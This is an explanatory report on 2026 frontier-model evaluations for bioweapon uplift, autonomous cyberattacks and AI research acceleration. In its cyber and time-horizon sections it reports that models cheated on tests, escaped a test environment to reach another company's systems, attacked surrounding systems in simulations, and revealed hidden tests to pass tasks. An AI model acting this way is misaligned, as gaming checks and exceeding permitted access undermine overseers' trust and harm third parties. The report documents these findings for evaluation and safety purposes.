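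A third test has the model run several weeks of laboratory work in simulation, using harmless stand-ins. The model has to design the experiment, operate the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without further guidance. The simulation avoids the hands-on problem by assuming an advanced, well-resourced facility, so it is more relevant to a capable institution than to a lone novice. OpenAI has not yet set a score that would count as concerning, so the test can show improvement between models but not whether any of them is close to a threshold.

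OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get ideas for new threats from a version of Astra without safeguards. The experts used short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialized knowledge might, and judged the model weak at combining known concepts into anything creative or novel. This is useful evidence about that kind of attacker, but it doesn't settle what specialists could get from the model with more detailed prompts.

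Anthropic mainly wants to know whether its models have reached CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, and not just CB-1, its threshold for known weapons. In June, it judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, again with some uncertainty. Claude Opus 5.5 followed later that month and differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

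The most informative test of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, was an exercise with teams of experts. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Of the 32 participants, split evenly between two research scenarios, 27 said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

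If a working day is eight hours, that would be a speedup of more than sevenfold. But this figure comes from the graders' estimate, not from a comparison with teams that worked without the model. The quality of the plans has improved much less than the speed. No report in the exercise, with this or any earlier model, has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 very good at reviewing literature and analyzing data but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

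Mowshowitz agrees that the model is probably below CB-2 but objects that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have put it above. Mowshowitz also doubts that this kind of exercise would warn Anthropic before someone found a way around the models' weaknesses. The first objection seems right, because readers can't tell how reassuring a feasibility score of 3 is without knowing whether the danger begins at 4 or at 9.

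Gemini 3 Pro, which Google DeepMind released in November 2025, scored far above expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The company still concluded that the model had not reached the Critical Capability Level for weapons, because its answers were generally not complete or detailed enough to help attackers significantly.

### The argument about hands-on skill

Some researchers think that information was never the main obstacle to making biological weapons. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the biodefense scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley examined several state programs and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She argued that success required more than money, scientists and published research. It also depended on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing a task and working beside others who can do it, and on an organization in which they could share it. On this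 view, a model with a perfect score on virology questions supplies information, which was already the easiest part to get.

Others think this protection is weaker than it looks. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and their SecureBio colleagues, 2026) argues that the simplest path to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, and warns biosecurity professionals against relying too much on attackers' inexperience. High troubleshooting scores strengthen this argument, because some so-called tacit knowledge is advice that an experienced colleague could put into words. A model that gives the same advice at any hour could considerably shorten a novice's training, even if it can't replace practice.

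The Active Site trial seemed at first to support the skeptics. Participants given models that outscored most virologists on written tests, with the biological filters off, did no better on the main outcome than those without them. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the trial and the study by Zhang and colleagues, calls the two the most rigorous attempts so far to replace theory with evidence. The Zhang study found that novices with AI could outperform experts on computer-based tasks, but the Active Site trial found that this advantage did not help novices complete laboratory work.

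But the results for individual tasks only partly fit the skeptics' account. Growing cells takes clean technique and a trained eye, so the researchers expected it to be hard for people without a teacher, but more than half of the internet group managed it, and the AI group did better. People struggled much more with a task that depended partly on analysis the models should have been good at. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the overall pattern as a positive trend without a statistically significant advantage on the core tasks.

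In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND re-examined the conversation transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out why that task had gone wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models had often given wrong advice at the planning stage, and that only 29 people ended up with a plan that could have worked. Hands-on skill had looked like the main problem because the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them completed the task. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones.

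Measured against those 29, the 12 successes give a rate of 41% instead of 21%. So much of the failure came from bad advice, which better models could correct. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. The researchers expect a trial with newer models could show more uplift.

The 41% is an upper estimate, as they acknowledge. People who arrived at a workable plan may also have been more careful or more able in the laboratory, and those with a bad plan might have failed even with a good one. Correct advice was also far from sufficient, since 17 of the 29 still didn't succeed. Better answers to old transcripts are weaker evidence than a new trial, because people with a better model would ask different questions and might make different mistakes.

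The results therefore partly support both sides. The trial supports the view that written scores overstate what a novice can do in a laboratory, but the reanalysis makes it much harder to explain the gap by clumsiness alone. Neither result is a reliable guide to the models of late 2026, which are considerably stronger than those the participants used.

The argument also concerns novices, who may not be the first people AI makes dangerous. Someone with laboratory training already has much of the tacit knowledge that novices lack, can spot a false answer more easily and may need help with only one or two steps. In exercises on paper, OpenAI's 2024 study found a larger gain for experts than for students, though the result was uncertain, and Anthropic's later trials found clear gains for biologists with PhDs. The published laboratory trials have tested novices, whose results did not match what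 plans on paper had suggested. They have not tested whether trained people's gains on paper would carry over to the laboratory.

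## Testing for the ability to carry out cyberattacks

Cyberattacks require no hands-on laboratory work, so testers can let a model attempt a whole attack on an isolated copy of the target and see whether it succeeds.

### Why cyber skills are easier to measure

Testers can usually check the result of a cyberattack test automatically. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to find a hidden piece of text, and a program checks whether its answer matches. These tests are also cheap to repeat. In the hardest simulated attack that the UK AI Security Institute has built, the fastest successful run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). By contrast, Active Site's laboratory trial in biology took 153 people and eight weeks, and could still easily have missed a real effect.

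Testers also have less need to recruit people. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) found that its members' cyber thresholds mostly concern either help for attackers with little expertise or attacks that a model carries out without human intervention. A model that can carry out attacks on its own can largely provide the help that inexperienced attackers need, because they only have to give it a goal. Tests of a model acting alone show less about how much it would help skilled, well-funded attackers. The Forum notes that company policies generally don't discuss these attackers, although they may be able to do the most harm.

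Automatic checks can be wrong, though. OpenAI found this with SEC-bench Pro, a public test in which models look for 183 known flaws in browser software. The grading program could not reliably determine whether a model had found the intended flaw, so OpenAI added a second AI agent to audit each attempt. Models also cheat, and the UK institute, usually called AISI, found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests.

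Testing can itself carry risk. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, left their test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. AISI later disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine tests had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. OpenAI now keeps ExploitGym offline throughout each run.

OpenAI also built simulations to test whether its models would do something similar again. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of these tests, and its successor GPT-6 Astra never did. But Astra made unauthorized attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models in AISI's simulations, so a model's good behavior in one simulation is weak evidence about how it will behave in another.

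### Isolated puzzles

The least realistic tests are capture-the-flag puzzles, and scores on them have risen quickly. GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's puzzles in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its puzzle set because the scores were too high to be informative.

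AISI's hardest puzzles were also becoming too easy by the spring of 2026. Digital Today, a Korean news site, reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of them on average and Claude Mythos Preview solved 68.6%. GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes 22 seconds to finish one puzzle that AISI thought might take a human expert about 12 hours.

Part of any score depends on how many attempts the model gets. If it succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

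$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a puzzle in 10% of attempts has about a 72% chance of solving it at least once in twelve attempts. Which figure matters depends on the target. An attacker can retry any number of times against a copy of a program on their own computer, but a failed attempt on a closely watched network may alert the defenders.

There are other reasons why solving puzzles is weak evidence that a model could attack defended targets. Each puzzle has a guaranteed solution and specifies what the model has to retrieve, while a real attacker has to work out what is worth trying. The solutions may also have been online when the model was trained. OpenAI's Fouad Matin told Axios that the main reason for concern in late 2025 was that models could work for long periods, which lets them keep trying until something works. He added that "in any defended environment this would be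 caught pretty easily".

Puzzles are more useful for tracking the speed of change. AISI uses tasks of different lengths to estimate a time horizon for cyber work alone. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time at 80% reliability was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than the faster trend predicted.

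AISI did not know whether this was a one-off jump or a new, faster trend, and the newest models it tested were starting to exceed what its tests could measure. For its February estimate, AISI also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. It has since found that raising such caps changes both how capable models appear and how fast they seem to be improving, so the estimated doubling time depends partly on the token cap.

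AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, recent open-weight models that anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. A high score for a closed model is therefore also an early warning that open-weight models may soon be as capable. Developers cannot monitor or switch off those models once someone has downloaded them.

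### Simulated company networks

A cyber range is a set of virtual computers arranged like a company's network. To complete one, a model has to get through many stages in a row, remember what it has learned and recover from dead ends. Puzzles hardly test these abilities. AISI's first two ranges were small and undefended, and the model started with access to the network. In tests AISI published in May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both ranges.

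AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI published the results on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

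| Range | Type of network | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small and undefended, with access already gained | Mythos Preview 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Small and undefended, with access already gained | Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Stronger controls, no planted way in | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed; GPT-5.6 Sol none |

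Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made only ten attempts each at The Last Ones, so the difference between their results could easily be chance. The Zero Energy result is much clearer, because GPT-6.2 Astra would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row if its true success rate were below about 78%. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the range to last "for a lot longer".

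All twelve runs were on the same network, so they are strong evidence about Zero Energy's network but weaker evidence about other companies' networks. A setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9. AISI had turned off the model's cyber safeguards, so the result measures the model's capability rather than what a member of the public could get it to do.

The range also had no security team watching it, which the Forum lists as a general weakness of cyber ranges. Zero Energy therefore shows that a model can get past existing security controls, but not whether it could do so while defenders were looking for intruders and shutting them out.

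Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 22 short challenges in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra's average success rate was 100% in simulated network attacks, up from Sol's 94%, and 100% in finding and using software flaws, up from 85%. In evasion, or avoiding detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. The set is small, but the results suggest that Astra is barely better than Sol at evasion, the skill most useful against an alert defender.

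This is only partly reassuring, because many organizations have no one watching their networks around the clock, and a five-hour attack could be over before staff arrive in the morning. In response to the Zero Energy result, the National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

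### Unknown flaws in real software

The most direct test is to give a model real, up-to-date software and ask it to find a zero-day, a flaw that nobody has reported. The testers don't plant any flaws, and the model cannot have memorized an unpublished answer. If the model finds a flaw, the software's maintainers can confirm that it is real.

Anthropic began its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill by having the model search for new zero-days, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Cheng, Lucas and colleagues were less worried about the model's ability to find flaws than about its ability to turn them into complete, working attacks, which they called a step change from earlier models.

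Anthropic's Mythos models helped uncover 271 security flaws in the Firefox browser, some up to 20 years old, according to Space Daily's *Claude Fable 5 is the first Mythos-class AI released to the public* (2026). This is harder to dismiss than a test score, because the flaws had survived years of checking by people motivated to find them. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, announced in April 2026 that version 150 fixed 271 flaws identified with Mythos Preview. The fixes suggest that the flaws were real, since maintainers usually confirm a flaw before repairing it.

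AI systems can also write fixes. CSIS reports that AI systems in the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the defense research agency DARPA, found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. The count of 18 can't be compared directly with Mythos's 271, because the two efforts searched different software with different amounts of computing.

The same problem affects claims about how big the Mythos jump was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence, including skeptics' objection that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. According to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki, Epoch concluded that Mythos's improvement at turning flaws into attacks was real and large, about seven months ahead of the trend. Epoch could not tell how much better Mythos was at finding flaws in the real world, because spending on the search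 had also risen sharply. A count of flaws is much easier to interpret if the developer also publishes what the search cost.

Later Mythos models have improved in smaller steps. Claude Mythos 5 was released in June, and Epoch described its gains on cyber benchmarks as modest. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or beat Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests and was the strongest cyber model it had released. Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards for general use and organizations must apply for access to Mythos.

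### GPT-6 Astra on known and unknown flaws

OpenAI's September tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much a model's score can depend on the choice of test. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which has 41 known flaws in a browser component, but 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress and combines the results of five attempts. ExploitGym, which has 869 known flaws, gives no partial credit.

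Memory may also have helped Astra on ExploitBench. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than Sol, and it found and used two zero-days. This is good evidence that its high score did not come only from memory.

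OpenAI and Irregular also ran several tests that are harder to pass from memory:

| Test | What the model must do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how privately written programs function without seeing their source code (best of four attempts) | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out a long attack with many stages (average success rate) | 27% | 59% |
| Sandbox Bench | Get past software similar to that in OpenAI's internal systems, almost always through a zero-day | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
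| FrontierCyber | Reach a security goal on current software or hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

Irregular's FrontierCyber tests whether models can find flaws in real products, without planting any flaws or telling the model where to look. Astra found zero-days (previously unknown flaws) in a widely used database system, a common browser and an up-to-date phone. The testers had switched off one of the browser's main protections, which a real attack would also have to get past.

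Irregular sorts the challenges by expected difficulty, but the labels did not predict the results well. Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top group, Elite. This is weak evidence of a limit, because a model with a 30% chance of solving each one would still fail all seven about 8% of the time.

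In its own most realistic test, OpenAI had experts set Astra to work on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. The experts could step in for safety and check the results, but they could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra broke through the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this version lacked some of the public release's defenses, so they asked Astra to try the public release, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. The operating system took Astra less than 12 hours.

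### Why the top threshold is still a judgment

OpenAI concluded from these results that Astra had reached its Critical level, whose definition refers to "hardened" targets. Irregular tested the same model and saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Both findings can be true because no single standard defines "hardened" and the test conditions differed. OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without access to the public internet. The Forum confirms that there is little agreement on what counts as state-of-the-art security, although several companies' thresholds depend on that definition.

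More tests would narrow the disagreement but probably wouldn't end it. The Forum advises developers to weigh several kinds of evidence, because a single test is unlikely to show whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold. For example, Zero Energy and OpenAI's browser test both involve serious attacks without human help, but a model could do well at one and badly at the other. The Forum also admits that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence would be enough.

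The answer also depends on which developer's threshold is used. According to the Forum's January 2026 comparison, one of Meta's cyber thresholds was the automated compromise of a company-scale network that follows best security practice. Zero Energy is fairly close to that description, whereas OpenAI's browser test is closer to the first half of OpenAI's own Critical definition. Microsoft's top level included meaningfully helping a low-skilled attacker find and exploit major flaws, which a model could do without being able to complete an attack alone.

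A model reaches another of Meta's thresholds if it can find and reliably exploit critical flaws in popular software "before defenders can find and patch them". Defenders now use the same models to search for flaws, so whether a model reaches the threshold depends partly on how fast defenders work. The same model could later fall below the threshold if maintainers got much better at fixing the flaws it finds.

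## Testing for the ability to speed up AI research

A model that speeds up AI research is dangerous mainly because of the models that follow it. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. If the pace of progress doubles, developers who used to have six months after a test to prepare safeguards have three, and the warning time shrinks for every dangerous capability at once.

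This ability is also hard to test directly. In a hacking test, a program can confirm that a model broke in, but no short test can show that a company's next model will arrive sooner, because that also depends on the company's staff, its chips and the quality of its ideas. Developers and outside testers therefore combine models' results on research-like tasks with evidence of what has changed inside the companies that use the models.

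### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known result on such tasks is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to complete each task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow person doesn't dominate the result. For most tasks without reliable human times, METR relies on an expert's estimate.

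METR then has the model attempt each task six times, which comes to about 1,000 runs. A program grades most of the work. Reviewers look for cheating by running automated searches and then reading the suspicious runs. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. In one common form it is:

$$P = \sigma(k(\log_2 h - \log_2 t))$$

*P* is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a skilled person time *t*, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *k* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The function *σ* is the same one as in the capability indexes. When *t* equals *h*, the part in brackets is zero and the probability is 50%. A model with a horizon of 8 hours and a *k* of 0.7 would complete about half of 8-hour tasks, 67% of 4-hour tasks and 80% of 2-hour tasks. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which for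 this model would be 2 hours.

The time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long a model can work on its own, as people often assume. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each project, so an 8-hour task is a day's work for a new contractor, and someone who already knew the code might finish it much sooner.

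### The latest values

At the start of 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's Ajeya Cotra predicted in January that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 came out weeks later with a horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) conceded that her forecast already looked much too conservative.

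| Model and treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | Roughly 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

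The intervals are wide because METR's tests had few very long tasks, and the human completion times for many of those were estimates. To locate the 50% point, testers need tasks that a model often fails. When a model passes nearly everything, the 50% point lies beyond the length of most tasks, and a few lucky or unlucky runs can change the estimate a lot. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Mythos Preview had reached that limit, so its result shows that it was very capable, but not whether its horizon was 20 hours or 50.

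When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the problem was cheating. METR (2026) found that the model put code into its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR had never detected so much cheating in a public model. It normally counts cheating as failure, which probably underestimates a model that could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, and raises the estimate at least 24-fold. A third method, discarding the cheating runs, left no data for several of the longest tasks, which R&D World says is why the upper end of the resulting interval is implausibly high. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

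On November 20, METR responded to the ceiling in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), adding tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work. GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), and the horizon of the best models is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. From 2019 to 2025, it grew a little under fourfold a year.

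### How far to trust the trend

A reanalysis in late November gives some idea of how uncertain such a figure is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) used METR's data but allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

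So the growth rate is more reliable than any single time horizon, with one exception ErnestScribbler could not test. If METR timed more skilled people on its harder tasks, the human times for those tasks would be too short, and the doubling time could change.

Multiplying the human time for a task by the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take humans about 30 minutes were hardly any harder for the models than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This matters most for the early part of METR's chart. For longer tasks, each doubling of human time added a fairly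 constant amount of difficulty, so the recent trend is easier to interpret.

A larger doubt is whether these tasks resemble research. Most have clear instructions and an answer that a program can check, whereas a researcher has to decide what is worth trying and when to give up on it. Developers find it harder to use reinforcement learning to train models to make such decisions, because it may take months to find out whether a choice was right.

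METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgment, and the models did badly on them. In one task, the models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI got a similar result with tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Epoch graded the work by hand and found that the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. A model with a week-long horizon can therefore still be a poor researcher, though it might be an extremely useful assistant to a good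 one.

### Evidence from inside the companies

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that direct evidence from AI companies is needed. A developer can compare its work before and after it adopts a new model, but it also chooses what to measure and usually does the measuring itself.

Research task suites are the most familiar evidence, and outsiders can run some of them. In CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. Research requires the ability to reproduce results, but it also requires new ideas, which CORE-Bench doesn't test.

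METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on harder tasks before its release in September. The model had to conduct open-ended research and write a report, take part in a budget version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and reason about conceptual arguments. METR had ten business days of access and could run only a few such tests. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text.

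In staff surveys, people who use a model estimate how much it helps them. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic, the median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview roughly quadrupled their output, according to gentic.news. By November, staff were informally reporting a gain of about twelvefold from internal models. These numbers are hard to interpret because people must imagine how long the same work would have taken without AI, and they may be doing work they would otherwise have skipped.

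Anthropic also used a staff survey to argue in its February Risk Report that Claude Opus 4.6 was safe. The survey asked whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) describes. When METR (2026) first reviewed the report, it found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

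A more specific measure compares the next step a model proposes in a research session with the one a person chose. gentic.news reports that the best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) and 64% in April 2026 (Mythos Preview). This tests research judgment more directly than most coding tests do. But choosing a good next step within a project is easier than deciding which project to start, and Anthropic still regards choosing projects as a human strength.

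Anthropic's August Risk Report includes the company's own test of whether a model could substitute for its researchers. According to Mowshowitz, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%. Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview, so its lower score suggests that differences of a few points may not mean much. Model 2's 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5 is more notable because it led by only 1.5 points, or about a month of progress, on Anthropic's general capability index. A developer that tracked only the index would have missed most of the gain in the ability to substitute for researchers.

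In September, Anthropic published a broader estimate in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. They could cover far more of it than staff could review, but the result depends on the models' judgment of themselves. Epoch found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so the 26% could be too high. The rise since February is better evidence than the 26% figure itself, if the models did not become more generous raters over those months.

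### Why more code does not mean equally faster research

Claude now writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic adds to its main software. In June, Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but said in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. The increase had passed 45-fold by the third quarter, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), though nobody thinks that Anthropic is making progress 45 times as fast.

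Writing code is only part of AI researchers' work. Suppose it takes 40% of their time and a model reduces that to zero. The rest still takes 60% of the original time, so they finish only about 1.7 times as fast (1/0.6). In practice the speedup is smaller because they also have to review the code. Some of the extra code may also be for experiments that nobody would have bothered to run if the code still took as long to write.

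Faster researchers also don't speed up everything that goes into a model. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that capability depends on both methods and training computation, and faster research directly speeds up only the improvement of methods. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If their work and the computation for experiments matter equally, making researchers four times as fast only doubles the rate at which they improve methods, because the number of chips hasn't changed.

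If methods and training computation had contributed equally to past progress, the overall speedup would be:

$$s = \frac{1 + \sqrt{u}}{2}$$

Here *u* is how many times faster AI makes the researchers. The square root comes from the shortage of chips for experiments, and the 1 represents training computation, which keeps growing at its old rate. The fourfold gain in the March poll would make overall progress 1.5 times as fast. Progress would be twice as fast only if researchers worked nine times as fast. The later twelvefold figure would make it about 2.2 times as fast.

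Allowing for other mixes, Cotra estimates that researchers would have to become four to nine times faster to double progress. Because they would also use up the easy ideas sooner, they would need still more help to sustain the new pace, so Cotra's best guess for the speedup now required is about tenfold. This is surprisingly close to what Anthropic's staff report, but it is only weak confirmation, since the staff figures are informal and Cotra considers the tenfold estimate very uncertain. Still, the same reasoning implies that even doubling overall progress would require an enormous change in how researchers work.

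### Has research sped up?

METR reviewed Anthropic's evidence three times in 2026 and became steadily more concerned about the pace. In May, it agreed with the February Risk Report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found that the report did not establish this. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. Its own tests persuaded it, along with the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR also objected that Anthropic had concentrated on full automation, when research could speed up dangerously well before then.

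In the public version of its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic described its research as significantly faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's capability threshold for automated research includes a doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

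In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public wording was technically consistent with the private estimate, but readers would reasonably have concluded that the company was further from the threshold than it was.

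METR published a much larger investigation on the same day. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also examined internal data on test scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

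Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence was Anthropic's capability index, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

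METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and again stressed the uncertainty. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if so, AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. These forecasters, who wrote the AI 2027 scenario, had not expected such a large speedup so soon. They now think an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

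Anthropic wrote in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who did not work on METR's investigation or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's estimate is compatible with either view because it is close to two, with error bars that extend well above and below.

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal capability index rose steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to extra computation and investment in the organization.

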